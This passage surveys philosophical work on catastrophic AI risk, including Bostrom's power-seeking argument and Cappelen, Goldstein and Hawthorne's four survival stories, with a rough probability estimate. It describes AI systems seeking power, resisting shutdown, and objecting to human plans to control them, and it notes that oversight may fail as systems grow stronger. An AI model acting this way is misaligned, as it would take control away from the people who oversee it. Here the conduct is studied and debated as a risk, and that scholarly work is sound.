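The survey separates two arguments that Bostrom had combined. The first is that advanced AIs may seek power as a means to their goals and may succeed, with catastrophic results, and that people might build such systems anyway. The second is that human-level AI would lead to rapid further progress and so to systems far more capable than people. Someone who doubts the rapid progress can still worry about power-seeking. The survey presents the arguments as plausible rather than proven and cites Thorstad among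 the doubters. *Artificial Intelligence* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2025), a companion survey in the same journal, reviews methods of making AI safe, such as examining the inner workings of models and designing systems that will not resist shutdown.

Kirk-Giannini held a fellowship in 2023 at the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce these risks, so the ties that critics complain about still exist. But a journal gives philosophers without such ties a chance to check the arguments and publish replies.

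Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose alignment survival story came up earlier, reduce the case to two premises in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe four ways in which that could happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
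- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

Cappelen and colleagues find a difficulty with each of four grounds for optimism about surviving AI. Companies are putting enormous talent and money into overcoming the scientific barriers to more powerful systems. A ban would need worldwide agreement, and every country would be tempted to break it. Machines might compete with us for resources and object to our plans to control them. Oversight would have to become more and more reliable as systems became more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues want optimists to say which of the four they are counting on, and argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence.

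The arithmetic favors optimists more than this suggests. Any one of the four would be enough, so the overall risk is the product of their chances of failing. If each has an even chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk is 1/16, or about 6%. To bring it below 1%, each needs a chance of a little over 68%, which is a confident estimate but not an unreasonable one. But the failures may be connected. Competition that prevents agreement on a ban might also lead to rushed safety tests, so an optimist cannot simply estimate each chance separately and multiply.

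The result also depends on what counts as destruction. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and include near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, both of which make the second premise easier to satisfy. They are also sympathetic to an objection to that premise, accepting that AIs might want some power but not enough to seek our extinction, just as countries seek power without wiping out every rival.

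Philosophers on both sides now argue these points at the same academic events. At MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kirk-Giannini asked what remained of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument after other philosophers had challenged its assumptions, and answered that there was still cause for serious concern. Thorstad then presented his case against the singularity hypothesis.
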